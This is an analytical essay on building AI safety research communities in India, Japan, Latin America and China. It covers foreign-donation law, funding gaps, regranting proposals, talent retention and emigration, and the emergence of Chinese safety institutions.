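India first passed a law on foreign donations in 1976 and replaced it in 2010 with the current Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA). An organisation must have operated for at least three years before it can register to receive foreign money, but a younger one can ask the government for permission to accept money for a specific project. The Press Information Bureau's *FCRA* (2026), an official factsheet that defends the law, describes it as a system of disclosure rather than a ban. It reports that about 16,200 associations received some 230 billion rupees from abroad in 2024–25, and scientific research is one of the permitted purposes.

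Foreign money reaches India, but the rules suit established charities better than new research groups. Since 2020, recipients have had to receive all of it at one branch of the State Bank of India in New Delhi, and may spend no more than 20% on administration, down from 50%. New rules of 22 June 2026 require organisations to register for particular purposes and particular states. A registration lasts five years, and to renew it an organisation must have used at least 1 million rupees of foreign money in the previous two years. A reading group that buys books and pays for a room would spend far less than that.

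The 2026 rules also restrict who can run such a group. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*, an organisation can't register if its directors, trustees or other key people include foreign nationals who aren't of Indian origin, unless the government makes an exception. Expatriates started or staffed many early AI safety groups elsewhere in Asia. Without an exception, they would have to leave the leadership of an Indian group to others before it could receive foreign money.

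India's 2020 ban on passing foreign money from one association to another is the change with the most serious consequences for field-building. Koskinen's main proposal for Japan is regranting, in which a local body receives one large grant and divides it among local people and groups. An Indian charity could not use foreign money to support other charities, though it could presumably still hire researchers itself.

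Employing a researcher may also avoid the Act altogether. According to ICNL, an organisation that specialises in non-profit law, the FCRA applies to foreign money that an individual receives for a definite educational, social or similar programme, but not to pay from an overseas employer. Fees that an organisation charges for services in the ordinary course of business don't count as foreign contributions either. An American laboratory could therefore employ a researcher in Bengaluru more easily than a foundation could give the same person a grant. But the researcher would be working for the laboratory and might add little to any Indian institution.

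A further amendment could make funders more cautious about buying equipment. It would create an authority to take over assets bought with foreign money when an organisation's registration ends, provisionally at first and then permanently if the organisation doesn't regain its registration in time. State authorities have been able to take charge of such assets since 2010, but they complained that the law gave them no workable way to manage them. The government introduced the bill in March 2026, and The New Indian Express' *FCRA Bill referred to JPC amid din in both Houses* (2026) reported in August that a 31-member parliamentary committee would examine it. The committee was still consulting on 5 December, when Outlook India's *Congress Asks Speaker Om Birla To Stall FCRA Bill* described an opposition request to keep the bill out of the session due to begin on 21 December.

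### A hundred people and two and a half salaries

Koskinen describes no such laws in Japan, so it is a better place to see what happens when no one addresses ordinary obstacles. AI safety meetings there began in 2018 and became more regular after AI Safety Tokyo started in January 2023. Koskinen lists the following groups outside government.

| Group | People | Funding | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
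| Shiba AI Lab | About 35 researchers | Almost none | Technical research |
| Independent researchers | About 25 | Almost none | Technical and governance research |
| AI Safety Tokyo | 6 board members | Almost none | Monthly seminars, governance work, conferences |
| AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) | 6 board members | Almost none | Monthly panel talks |
| AGI Hub | 4 board members | $1,250 a month for one employee | Explaining extreme risks to the public |
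| TARA Tokyo | 3 part-time teaching assistants | About half a salary | Teaching technical skills |
| Other groups | About 25 part-time volunteers | Almost none | Student chapters, hackathons, translation |

The list adds up to 104 people, though some probably appear under more than one heading. Together they are expected to fill only 2.5 full-time-equivalent paid posts in 2027. Yet they organised about 80 events in a year and taught ARENA, a demanding course in the programming and machine learning skills that alignment research requires. Members of Shiba AI Lab have presented work at ICML and ICLR, two of the leading machine learning conferences. ALIGN was set up to build an "ecosystem of researchers and practitioners", according to slides by Takahashi (2024), but for now its six board members mostly organise talks.

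Japan also had an annual international conference. Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and the Tokyo company Araya hosted the first in 2023. AI Safety Tokyo then ran the Technical AI Safety conference in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 the conference moved to Oxford, where a university AI governance group hosted it with Noeon Research. Japanese students who could have attended for the price of a train ticket now have to pay for a flight to Britain. Koskinen is partly proud of the move, because the event was good enough to interest Oxford, but says Tokyo lacked the funded organisations to keep it.

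Koskinen also knows about a dozen people who came to Japan from overseas, did independent AI safety research for six months, couldn't get funding and left the field. Koskinen has spoken to roughly a third of the community, and so guesses that the true number is two to four times higher, or 24 to 48. This guess is rough and could be too high, because Koskinen runs a central group and may already know most of those who left. Some had completed well-known training programmes such as MATS. Much of any money Western funders spent on that training was wasted because the researchers couldn't get a modest salary afterwards.

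Japan fits poorly with the claim that a lack of intermediaries is the main obstacle. People in the field there know the Western courses, have run conferences with Western partners and can write a grant proposal in good English, yet they have almost no money. But many of them came from abroad, and the groups have trouble bringing English and Japanese speakers together. TARA Tokyo complains of a lack of English-speaking student groups. So Japan may have plenty of people whom Western AI safety circles would trust but few whom Japanese professors and engineers would, though Koskinen doesn't give a count of either.

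### Testing the $2.1 million estimate

In 2026, people close to Koskinen submitted about 20 to 25 grant applications, and only tiny ones for event venues succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it seems that funders overlook Japan. If each application had an independent 10% chance of success, 20 in a row would still fail about 12% of the time (0.9^20). Competition for AI safety money and places is also severe in Britain and the United States, and nobody has published a matching figure for applicants there with similar experience. The current approach isn't working for this group, but it is unclear from these results whether the funders undervalued the proposals or the proposals were weak.

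Koskinen puts Japan's funding gap at about $2.1 million for 2027. This is the difference between what the groups expect to have and what they would need to work at their most effective, in Koskinen's judgement. Filling it would raise the number of full-time paid staff from 2.5 to 44, mostly researchers. The gap divided by the added staff should be close to the cost of employing one of them:

$2,100,000 ÷ (44 − 2.5) ≈ $50,600

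But Koskinen estimates that a researcher costs $60,000 a year, with a salary of about $40,000 and roughly $20,000 for taxes, insurance and accounting. At that rate, 41.5 more people would cost $2.49 million, almost $400,000 above the stated gap. The difference could arise because about ten of the 44 would be support staff, who may earn less than researchers, and because some people might start partway through the year. Koskinen also thinks the plan would work well with anything from $1.5 million to $3.2 million, so the discrepancy doesn't undermine it.

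The $40,000 salary is a more serious uncertainty. It is an average for mid-career researchers in Japan, but the people AI safety groups most want could probably earn more at technology companies. If the extra staff cost an average of $80,000 each instead of $60,000, the total would be $3.3 million, slightly above the top of Koskinen's range. Japan would still be cheaper than the United States, where Koskinen estimates that even a junior researcher costs an employer $105,000 to $140,000.

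The groups would also have to find about 35 good researchers, and people to supervise them, within a year. About 60 people are already working unpaid, according to the list above, but unpaid work is weak evidence that someone deserves a full-time post. The field is short of experienced supervisors, and Koskinen doesn't say who would direct so many new employees. A funder might reasonably prefer to start smaller. Koskinen calculates that clearing the groups' worst operational problems would take at least $426,000, enough for about seven employees at $60,000 each. But Koskinen would probably change the plan if the groups received only that much, partly because a small first grant would suggest that little money would follow in later years.

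Based on the arithmetic, the estimate seems too low, at least on the cost per person, although Koskinen's interest in the outcome is a reason to suspect it is too high. That interest could just as easily lead Koskinen to overstate how much the new staff would achieve. Koskinen expects at least ten times as much impact from the money, but offers no evidence that would let a reader check this.

### Japan's AI safety institute

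The Japanese government has its own AI safety institute, the Japan AISI. It opened in February 2024 after the Hiroshima AI Process, an international effort to agree on rules for advanced AI (J-AISI, 2026). According to Koskinen, its funding rose from about $2.4 million in one supplementary budget to $56 million in the next. The $2.1 million the volunteers want is less than 4% of that $56 million.

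The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) can't easily fund local researchers. It describes its job as doing research to assist the government, working on evaluation methods and standards, and bringing companies and other organisations together. It does not run a grant programme. Japan's public money for outside AI safety research goes mainly through commissioned projects and computing subsidies, which suit companies and large consortia. Each payment also comes with reporting requirements that are hardly worth meeting for a $20,000 grant.

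Koskinen also blames the institute's position within the government. Its secretariat is part of an information technology promotion agency under the economics ministry (METI), which wants to attract investment in more capable AI. Many of the staff are on loan from companies or ministries. Several leaders are still executives at large technology firms, so they have limited time for the institute and may have divided loyalties. Koskinen adds that many employees know little about AI safety and aren't much interested in it, but this judgement is informed hearsay, based on conversations with people at the institute or close to it.

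Some outside evidence supports this. CSIS (2025), an American think tank, found that only METI and the communications ministry had any AI expertise, and not much. The Cabinet Office, which draws up strategy for the whole government, relied on short-term loans of staff from those two ministries. CSIS was explaining why Japan kept revising its AI strategy up to 2022, before the institute existed. The government has since promised to expand the institute, which had 31 staff as of April 2026, counting people who also worked elsewhere. Its near-term target was 60, and the prime minister had given instructions to aim for about 200.

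An institute with 31 staff can't spend $56 million mostly on salaries, so much of the money presumably goes to computing and contracts. A Tokyo start-up has one of the contracts, to build an environment for testing the most capable AI models. Ajay, a research engineer there, also does independent research with Shiba AI Lab and teaches ARENA. This suggests that public money could support the volunteers without a grant programme, if companies that win contracts for evaluation work hire some of them. The volunteers would have to work on what the government wants tested, which may not be what worries them most.

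Koskinen hasn't given up on the institute but is pessimistic about getting money from it. Persuading it or the Cabinet Office would take a lot of time in individual meetings. Koskinen knows people who would do this for a salary, but nobody who wants to do it as a volunteer. Japan does seem to lack intermediaries between its AI safety volunteers and its own officials, rather than between Japan and the West.

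### One application instead of five

Koskinen mainly proposes setting up a Japanese non-profit for regranting. Suppose 20 people each apply to five foreign funders. They write 100 applications, and each funder reads 20. If they each send one application to a local fund instead, and the fund applies to the five funders for all of them, the total is 20 + 5 = 25. In general, *n* applicants and *m* funders need *n* × *m* applications without a local fund and *n* + *m* with one, so the reduction grows as more people apply.

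The example overstates how much time people in Japan would save. People close to Koskinen sent only 20 to 25 applications in all in 2026, about as many as the example requires even with a local fund. Most potential applicants avoided the work by not applying. A local fund would instead give them access to more funders, because one form in a familiar format could reach five funders instead of one or none. The fund could also give applicants feedback, hold a reserve to cover the months between grants, and accept foreign money for people who can't receive it directly. Running it would cost less than 2% of the money if the groups got the full $2.1 million, and nearly 6% if they got the minimum.

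Koskinen doesn't discuss another danger of a single local fund, which is that researchers it turns down may have nowhere else to apply, whereas those rejected by one foreign funder can try another. This matters most for unusual research, where experts disagree about what is promising. Foreign funders might unintentionally make the problem worse by sending every Japanese applicant to the local fund.

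If the local fund failed to raise money, none of the 20 researchers would get any. Suppose five funders each approve 10% of applications, independently of one another. A researcher who applies to all five has a 41% chance of at least one grant, so if all 20 did this, about eight could expect some money. If the local fund applied to the same five with the same odds, there would be a 59% chance that it raised nothing. The fund would have to be much more persuasive than the researchers. It might be, since grantmakers with little time should prefer one careful proposal to 20 hurried ones, but in its first year it would have no track record to show them.

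Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a community of about a hundred people. Members of any selection committee would know most of the applicants, and some would run groups that wanted the same money. Koskinen, who is promoting the fund, directs one of these groups. Reviewers from other countries could judge the difficult cases, and the fund could publish the reasons for its decisions. The most useful protection would be for foreign funders to keep accepting direct applications from Japan. This would reduce the saving, but people with unusual ideas would have somewhere else to apply.

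### Would money help without a strategy?

In a reply to Koskinen on LessWrong, Ajay argues that Japan's lack of a field strategy is a more basic problem than its lack of money. A field strategy, as Ajay uses the term, is a research speciality that suits a country's circumstances and that its officials, researchers and diplomats all promote. Ajay says Singapore, the Philippines and South Korea have made progress on one, while Japan is "nowhere close". Ajay accepts that money is the main problem for countries with a clear strategy, but writes that more of it "won't change anything at all" for the others.

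The argument is mainly about attracting people. A low cost of living and the offer of a salary won't bring a good researcher to Tokyo from abroad if nobody can say which problems Japan wants to solve or what job might follow. Ajay complains that the Japan AISI doesn't appear on panels at major AI safety events, so outsiders can't find out what it is working on. Ajay also wants Koskinen's groups to decide what Japan is especially well placed to do before asking for funding.

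Ajay has interests on both sides. The Japan AISI and the Cabinet Office pay Ajay's employer, which would probably get more business if government evaluation work had a larger role. But Ajay also criticises those agencies and works with groups that would benefit from Koskinen's plan. Ajay and Koskinen also disagree about how much the Japanese public knows. Koskinen writes that people there have hardly heard of extreme AI risks. Ajay points to a major newspaper that put an AI incident on its front page and explained scenarios from the Western AI safety debate, though one front page is weak evidence of what readers understood.

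Some of the best evidence for Ajay's view is in Koskinen's own account of the Japan AISI. The institute's funding grew more than twentyfold from one supplementary budget to the next, yet according to Koskinen it mainly produces guides, standards and summaries and has published no evaluation of a leading model. Much of the new money may not have been spent yet. Even so, the institute has a large budget and still lacks a research agenda that impresses either Koskinen or Ajay.

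For the volunteers, "won't change anything at all" is too strong. The dozen researchers whom Koskinen saw leave were already working on AI safety in Japan. They needed money for rent, which a national strategy would not have given them. Developing a strategy and persuading officials also takes paid time, which the volunteers don't have. Ajay is drafting a plan for Japan alongside a full-time job, teaching and research, so it would make little sense to hold back a few salaries until the strategy is finished.

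Ajay's objection is stronger after the first year. The salaries would have to be paid again in 2028, and Koskinen expects the groups to grow by at least 25% a year. If costs grew at the same rate, they would rise from $2.1 million to $2.6 million in 2028 and $3.3 million in 2029, with foreign donors still paying for nearly everything. The groups will need permanent employers in Japan, and a Japanese university, ministry or company is more likely to hire people who work on a problem it already cares about.

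A funder could therefore pay the most promising people now, for two or three years rather than six months, and ask each group which Japanese institution might eventually employ them. Evaluating advanced models is an obvious source of such jobs, since the government has started to pay for it. If no Japanese institution has hired any of these researchers by the time the grants end, there will be good reason to think Ajay was right about what Japan was missing.

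## Keeping trained people: the case of Latin America

A country can train good people for years and still have no AI safety field if nobody there hires them after their fellowships. Latin America is a clear case. Organisers there built several popular training programmes before the region had any university groups, institutes or companies that pay people to do AI safety work year after year.

### After the course

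Graduates of these programmes tend to go one of four ways. Some take a safety job abroad. Others join a company that makes AI more capable, which usually pays better and needs many of the same skills. Some stay and volunteer alongside an ordinary job, and the rest leave the field, as the dozen researchers Koskinen knew in Japan did.

*Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) describes the work of a volunteer organiser. Gelves, a political scientist with a full-time job, spent six weeks organising a weekend research contest in Colombia. The contest had about 40 places and 179 applicants. Of the 33 people who came, 25 handed in a report, and most had never done AI safety research. The event cost about $3,430, not counting Gelves's unpaid time. Gelves concluded that the limit was organisers' time, not talent or money. But Gelves would do the work full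 time for a salary, so organisers' lack of time is partly due to a lack of money for salaries.

Afterwards, 14 of the 16 participants who answered a survey said they were trying to move into AI safety. Gelves advises treating this result with caution, and it is unclear who in Colombia would hire the participants.

Training can even make people more aware of this problem. Condor Camp, a residential programme that began in Brazil, ran a week-long camp for 24 people in South Africa in 2024 and asked them before and after what obstacles they faced. According to Condor Camp's *AI Safety Camp South Africa*, the number worried about their lack of knowledge fell from 15 to 8, while the number worried about funding rose from 5 to 10. Participants had learned a good deal about the subject and, it seems, had also become more aware of how few funders would pay them to work on it.

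A student group in Rio de Janeiro had trouble even recruiting the strongest candidates. *1 year update on impactRIO, the first AI safety group in Brazil* reports that the organisers could name dozens of talented people already studying or researching how to build AI systems. These people were hard to recruit because the group couldn't show them a clear path, and nobody at their university supervised safety research, so a student who switched subjects would have had to give up a supervisor.

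Retention limits how large a country's AI safety field can grow. Suppose training programmes bring in 20 newcomers a year, and half the people in the field leave each year. The field stops growing at 40 people, because 20 then leave each year and 20 arrive. In general, with *T* newcomers a year and a yearly retention rate of *r*, the field settles at *T* ÷ (1 − *r*) people.

| Newcomers per year | Share who stay each year | Size of the field | People with five or more years' experience |
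|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 40 | about 1 |
| 40 | 50% | 80 | 2 or 3 |
| 20 | 80% | 100 | about 33 |

Doubling the training doubles the field but still leaves hardly anyone who could supervise the newcomers. Raising retention from 50% to 80% instead produces a somewhat larger field, with about 33 experienced people. These rates are illustrative, and real ones would change as people gained experience. Still, if a country trains many people and keeps few, its field will consist mostly of newcomers however long its programmes run.

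### From easy money to the FTX collapse

In mid-2023, the Brazilian organiser who worked on Condor Camp divided the recent history of field-building in poorer countries into three phases. In the first, up to November 2022, money was fairly easy to get. Funders were willing to pay for experiments, partly to find out whether a new country had any talent. Bright generalists with little background in AI safety often ran these experiments. The idea for Condor Camp came from a staff member at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the EA movement. Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* includes an account by a later director, who took over after a pilot and a year of experiments.

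The most expensive of these experiments may have been a residency in Mexico City, which opened on 1 November 2022. Its announcement, *Mexico EA Fellowship*, offered free rooms and office space to about 35 people at a time. In return, residents would spend four to eight hours a month on tasks such as giving talks at universities and mentoring younger members. The FTX Future Fund, a charity funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was paying for it.

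FTX collapsed within two weeks of the opening. Kahn (2022) reported in *Fortune* that billions of dollars meant for good causes had disappeared and that people were questioning the philosophy behind the donations. The Future Fund's leaders resigned in an open letter saying that they could no longer process grants (quoted in Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development*). EA organisations then cancelled public outreach in much of the world.

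The residency ran until the end of January, but without its planned events for local people. According to *Reflecting on the EA Mexico Residency Fellowship*, it cost about $332,600. One participant complained in the comments that most fellows weren't Mexican and that many had little to do with the Mexican members. The participant calculated that the same money could have paid eight Latin American organisers $40,000 each for a year. An organiser replied that the aim had always been to connect Latin Americans with the international movement, and that funders had been willing to pay for both residencies and salaries at the time. That reply is fair, since the organisers could not have foreseen the crisis, but salaries paid in advance would have kept eight people at work through it.

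In the second phase, from November 2022 to March 2023, the damage spread well beyond projects funded by FTX. Other grantmakers became slower and more cautious, and scandals over racism and sexual harassment involving prominent people made the movement's name a liability. The Brazilian organiser saw many projects in poorer countries freeze or close, but gives no count of the closures. Some projects received money months later, but by then the people running them had moved on or no longer wanted such an unstable life.

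The organiser thinks such interruptions do more damage in poorer countries because young people there more often help pay their family's bills. Suppose two graduates each receive $2,000 a month for six months. One spends $800 a month and saves $7,200, enough to live on for nine months. The other, who also supports relatives, spends $1,800 a month and saves $1,200, enough for about 20 days. If the next grant takes three months to arrive, the second graduate has to find another job. That graduate may also feel, as the organiser sometimes did, that people from such countries get only a few chances at a good career and can't risk one on an uncertain field.

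The third phase began in March 2023, when an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems brought the subject wide attention. Funders started giving again but expected more of applicants. The organiser now worried about amateurs, because a minister or professor who had a poor first meeting with one AI safety group could easily turn to one of the many other groups with views on AI. The advice was to start small, for instance by training a few colleagues, and to approach officials only after building a record.

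### What was left in 2026

By 2026 two of the best-known programmes from these years, Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, had closed. The Brazilian researcher who mapped AI safety work across the region reported the closures but gave no reason for them. FTX's collapse can't be the whole explanation, because Condor Camp received its largest known grants afterwards and the fellowship took place in January and February 2024.

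The fellowship might have had little lasting effect in Mexico even if it had continued. *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* invited students and early-career researchers from any country to spend eight weeks at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, and allowed mentors to work remotely. A fellow could do excellent work there and then go home to another country. Mexican organisers have carried on without the fellowship. AI Safety México ran hubs in Mérida and Guadalajara for the 2026 contest that Gelves joined from Bogotá.

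The region's largest community is now the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), which started in 2024. *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, BAISH's request for donations, reports more than 250 members in a WhatsApp group. Monthly social events draw 50 to 80 people, about half of them new. More than 80 people have taken its courses, and six went through the first round of AISAR, a research scholarship at the University of Buenos Aires. The second round has 15 places.

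BAISH members also publish research on whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, on having AI systems debate each other so that a human can judge their answers, and on tests for dangerous knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. Much of this work began in weekend contests or appeared at workshops. A good idea from a weekend contest needs months of further work, but the people who had it usually have to return to their studies or jobs.

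The researcher who made the map found no Latin American university that had a technical alignment group with its own academic posts and computing. The University of Buenos Aires may come closest. BAISH lists a sister project there, FAIR, and describes it as an AI safety research organisation. Whether FAIR counts as an exception depends on whether the university pays its researchers for this work, and for how long.

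No Latin American government runs an AI safety institute either, or belongs to the international network of such institutes. Brazil has announced plans for one focused on environmental uses of AI, and two Brazilian think tanks have proposed another with a broader remit. Diário de Notícias' *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 milhões para desenvolver IA e supercomputador* reports a government AI package of 2.2 billion reais that includes a supercomputer and a national cloud service. National science councils in the region also fund AI research, but the map identifies no programme specifically for safety. A small share of these budgets could support a safety research group for years if officials thought the subject mattered.

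### Where the money comes from

The map's author believed that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had given roughly $800,000 to build AI safety capacity in the region. The funder's own records add up to more than twice that. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2023) records a grant of $301,197 and its *Condor Camp* (2024) records another of $652,465, which already total $953,662. The funder also gave $390,155 for a programme on AI risks at ITAM.

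Three smaller grants bring the total to about $1.72 million. Open Philanthropy's *Carreras con Impacto* lists $189,000 for mentoring and online courses in Spanish, and Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) lists $77,000 for the AISAR scholarships. Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* lists $110,000 for policy work in Latin America and the European Union. Several of these projects also dealt with pandemics or nuclear war, so the total for AI safety alone was lower. For comparison, the same funder has promised BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years.

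Most of the $1.72 million paid for camps, courses and fellowships. BAISH budgets $3,000 a month, or $36,000 a year, for a senior full-time post in Buenos Aires. At that rate, Condor Camp's funding alone could have employed five people for five years, with about $54,000 left over. This would have been difficult in 2023, when there were few experienced Latin Americans to hire and nobody to supervise beginners. But a funder could have kept paying for camps while also funding one or two posts.

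BAISH, for example, is run by sixteen volunteers, and the terms of its existing grants forbid spending on salaries. Its directors have donated their own money to hire a part-time operations lead and some community managers. In 2026 they were asking for $27,000 to fund one and a half posts for six months, after which they would presumably need to raise more.

BAISH's funders are less independent of one another than they appear. It lists grants of $12,500 from Coefficient Giving, $15,000 from BlueDot and $6,000 from Kairos, which supports university groups. But Coefficient Giving is a major funder of BlueDot, and Kairos has announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, all three sources could shrink together. Something similar happened after FTX collapsed, when organisers who had avoided relying on one donor found that the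 others had become cautious too.

The map's author argues that dependence on foreign donors also makes local institutions wary, because they don't want to look like branches of somebody else's movement. Malagon, an organiser in Mexico, complained that a new shared workspace was expensive, gave the wrong impression and didn't reflect what people working locally wanted, but acknowledged that this view might be biased. Local members had little power over such decisions because the money wasn't theirs.

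The Rio group lost its university's support in 2024, but this is weaker evidence of distrust. The university objected to the group's existence, and the organisers thought this happened because they hadn't got permission from all the relevant people. Several EA organisations supported the group, but the organisers don't say in their report whether this worried the university.

Unstable funding and distrust can reinforce each other. A dean who suspects a foreign agenda won't create a post, so the group keeps relying on foreign grants, which confirms the dean's suspicion. When the grants stop, the dean has another reason to think AI safety was a fad. Money from a science council or a local company would help with both problems, even if it covered only part of a salary.

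Programmes close for lack of money elsewhere too. Arkose, which introduced mid-career machine learning professionals to AI safety through individual calls, shut down after applying to all the major funders of field-building. Its staff could look for work with other employers in the field, but in Bogotá or Rio, the end of one programme may remove the only place where people were doing this work.

### What became of the trainees

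Few of these programmes have published figures on what their graduates do now. Condor Camp's are the most detailed for Brazil. It contacted one group a year after their camp and the next group six months after theirs, and 70% replied. It reports that 4% held AI safety positions, 23% had done some AI safety research, and 25% were working on community building.

These percentages come from very few people. FGV's *Condor Camp*, an article from a Brazilian university that had seven students at the third camp, says there were only 17 places for Brazilians, so the 4% is probably one or two people. The examples of a "position" include a place on SPAR, which is a research training programme rather than a permanent job. Condor Camp published the figures to raise money, and graduates with good news were probably more likely to reply.

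A quarter of respondents were doing community building, about six times as many as had positions in the field. This could help the field grow if there were jobs for the people they recruit, but without jobs, those recruits may mostly become community builders themselves.

BAISH reports that it helped at least 5 members, including some of its directors, into full-time AI safety roles, and 20 into fellowships and training elsewhere. The employers it names include Apart Research and 80,000 Hours, both foreign. It doesn't say how many of the members in full-time roles still live in Argentina, and a person can work for a foreign employer without moving.

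Carreras con Impacto, a programme for students across Latin America, received 1,449 applications for its online courses and accepted 351 people. About two-thirds finished, and ten went on to mentored projects, three of them on AI. Its 2024 report gives satisfaction scores and next steps, such as further courses, but no job figures. Two of the ten later co-founded a Colombian AI safety group. One of them, Gelves, stayed as an unpaid organiser and ran the Bogotá contest two years afterwards.

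The AI Futures Fellowship doesn't appear to have published comparable results. Together, these programmes report perhaps half a dozen full-time jobs, and none says how many of its graduates work on AI safety in their own country.

International programmes have somewhat better figures. BlueDot Impact found that 123 (36%) of the 342 people who took its 2022 course were working roughly full time on AI safety, up from 18 when they began. Most of those who moved into the field had wanted to before the course. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned, estimated that 5 to 10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. Condor Camp's result is close to the bottom of that range, but one more job could have doubled it, so it isn't good evidence that Brazilians do worse than others.

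A more useful report would include how many people a programme trained, how many had paid AI safety work two years later, which country they lived in and who paid them. A funder could then tell whether a country trains too few people or loses the people it trains.

### Is emigration a success?

Someone might object that this emigration matters little, because if a Brazilian moves to London and does good research on how to control advanced AI, Brazilians benefit as much as everyone else. The researcher is also likely to do better work there, with experienced colleagues and enough computing power. One person who analysed young Chileans' options concluded, with some regret, that most of the best were in the United States, China, Britain and the EU. Many preferred to work locally but seldom had a strong argument that it would do more good.

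The argument for emigrating is often right in individual cases. A graduate in Santiago who can't find paid safety work at home may be choosing between a laboratory in London and a data science job at a bank. If the graduate emigrates, the world gains a researcher, and Chile's AI safety field loses someone it wasn't going to employ.

The gain to the world is smaller than it looks, though, because safety jobs and fellowships abroad attract so many applicants that if the graduate turned down a place in London, somebody else would usually take it. The gain is the difference between what the two would contribute, which may be large if the graduate has a rare talent and close to nothing otherwise. The organiser from Condor Camp also questioned how much the programmes themselves add, since the most talented students might have found opportunities abroad without them. The organiser had also seen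 that emigrants don't always stay in safety work.

The loss at home can be larger because there may be nobody to replace the emigrant. Once a university has one researcher who can supervise safety projects, students can do them, and some may become supervisors themselves. In 2024 the Rio group could list only about five Brazilian researchers who worked full time on AI safety, so losing one would hurt Brazil much more than it would hurt London, which has several hundred.

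Emigrants can still help from abroad. For the Bogotá contest, a Colombian researcher at OpenAI gave a talk by video, and other specialists advised teams online from Europe. But the strongest technical mentors were available only online, and the technical teams told Gelves they needed more in-person help. Gelves also wrote that Colombia's best technical people in AI safety are few, and that most of them live abroad.

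When trained people leave, their country also loses some of its future intermediaries. A Colombian at a leading laboratory abroad knows the research and can recommend a student to a foreign funder. But an intermediary also needs the trust of professors, officials and employers in Bogotá, which tends to weaken with time away. Someone who returns for a term each year, or supervises a student jointly with a local professor, might keep that trust while working abroad, but giving an occasional talk probably isn't enough.

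Emigration can be good for the researcher and for the world while leaving the home country without an AI safety field. Funders could offer some young researchers jobs at home comparable to those abroad, since it would be wrong to ask them to turn down good jobs for unpaid local work. Five-year posts in Buenos Aires would also show why people leave. If researchers took these posts and stayed, the main reason was probably the lack of local employers. If they still left for London, better colleagues and computing mattered more, and a few salaries would not be enough to keep them.

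## How AI safety research grew in China

Since 2023, China has gained universities and companies that pay people to work on AI safety year after year, which Latin America still lacks. In April 2023, Lao Mein blamed the absence of a Chinese field on a lack of intermediaries and expected five more years of the same approach to change nothing. More than three and a half years later, most of these claims can be checked.

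### A few worried scientists

Some Chinese AI researchers were already worried about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, trace what that worry led to, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. In 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led the development of AI principles that included keeping the technology safe and controllable. In 2021 the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control at all times. The norms came from an advisory body chaired by Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

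The idea that people might lose control of AI had reached a Chinese ministry two years before Lao Mein's post, but it had little effect there. Regulators cared mainly about "content security", which means keeping a system's output within the limits the Communist Party sets for public speech.

The heads of two state-backed laboratories, Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, have also been among the Chinese scientists who talk most about safety. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers them partly because they had received less attention from Western media than others had.

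Meanwhile, EA-linked organisers had been running fellowships and forums and translating essays. Brian Tse's field-building group, Concordia AI, was one of the organisations with roots in that scene. Ng calls it a "social enterprise" in *AI Policy in China*. It publishes research and also sells consulting, which lets it earn money inside China.

### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

A month after Lao Mein's post, leading Chinese academics and businesspeople signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One of them was Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The signatures created no jobs, but a student in Beijing who wanted to work on the subject could now point to senior Chinese scientists who took it seriously.

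In October, Chinese and Western scientists met near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and called for coordinated action on research and governance. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, is a main convener. In later statements, participants warned of existential risks from rogue AI systems and malicious use of AI.

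Britain's decision to invite China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 was controversial at the time. China signed the summit's declaration, which mentioned "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. Britain and the United States used the occasion to announce their AI safety institutes. According to Singer and colleagues, these announcements gave a small group of well-connected Chinese experts the idea of setting up a counterpart.

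Domestic regulation was developing separately. According to The Cognitive Revolution, an American podcast whose host spent two weeks in China in July 2026, the government barred companies from launching their answers to ChatGPT for about six months in 2023 while it wrote standards. Lao Mein had been right to doubt Western optimism about the rules. The final version, issued in July 2023, was looser than the draft Lao Mein had written about. It gave development and safety equal weight, and the tests it required were mostly for politically sensitive content.

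### A safety institute without a laboratory

Max Tegmark, an American physicist and AI safety campaigner, raised the idea of a Chinese institute at a conference of the Beijing Academy in June 2024, and several Chinese panellists liked it. The following month the Party's Third Plenum, which sets economic and social policy for five years, adopted the goal of a system for supervising AI safety. The plenum didn't specify which risks the system would cover. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but a senior official in Jiangsu Province wrote in the *People's Daily* that the goal required research on "frontier safety technology".

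Institutions in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become China's national AI safety institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent it. Zeng announced one network and later ran a Beijing municipal institute. The contest ended in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted at a side event of the AI summit in Paris.

CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, so the government did not have to choose among them. When Singer and colleagues examined it in mid-2025, it seemed to have no budget, research team or staff of its own, and its telephone number was at Tsinghua. Its British counterpart had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, which fits what seemed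 to be its main job, representing China abroad. The association's English name puts safety before development, the reverse of the order in its Chinese name.

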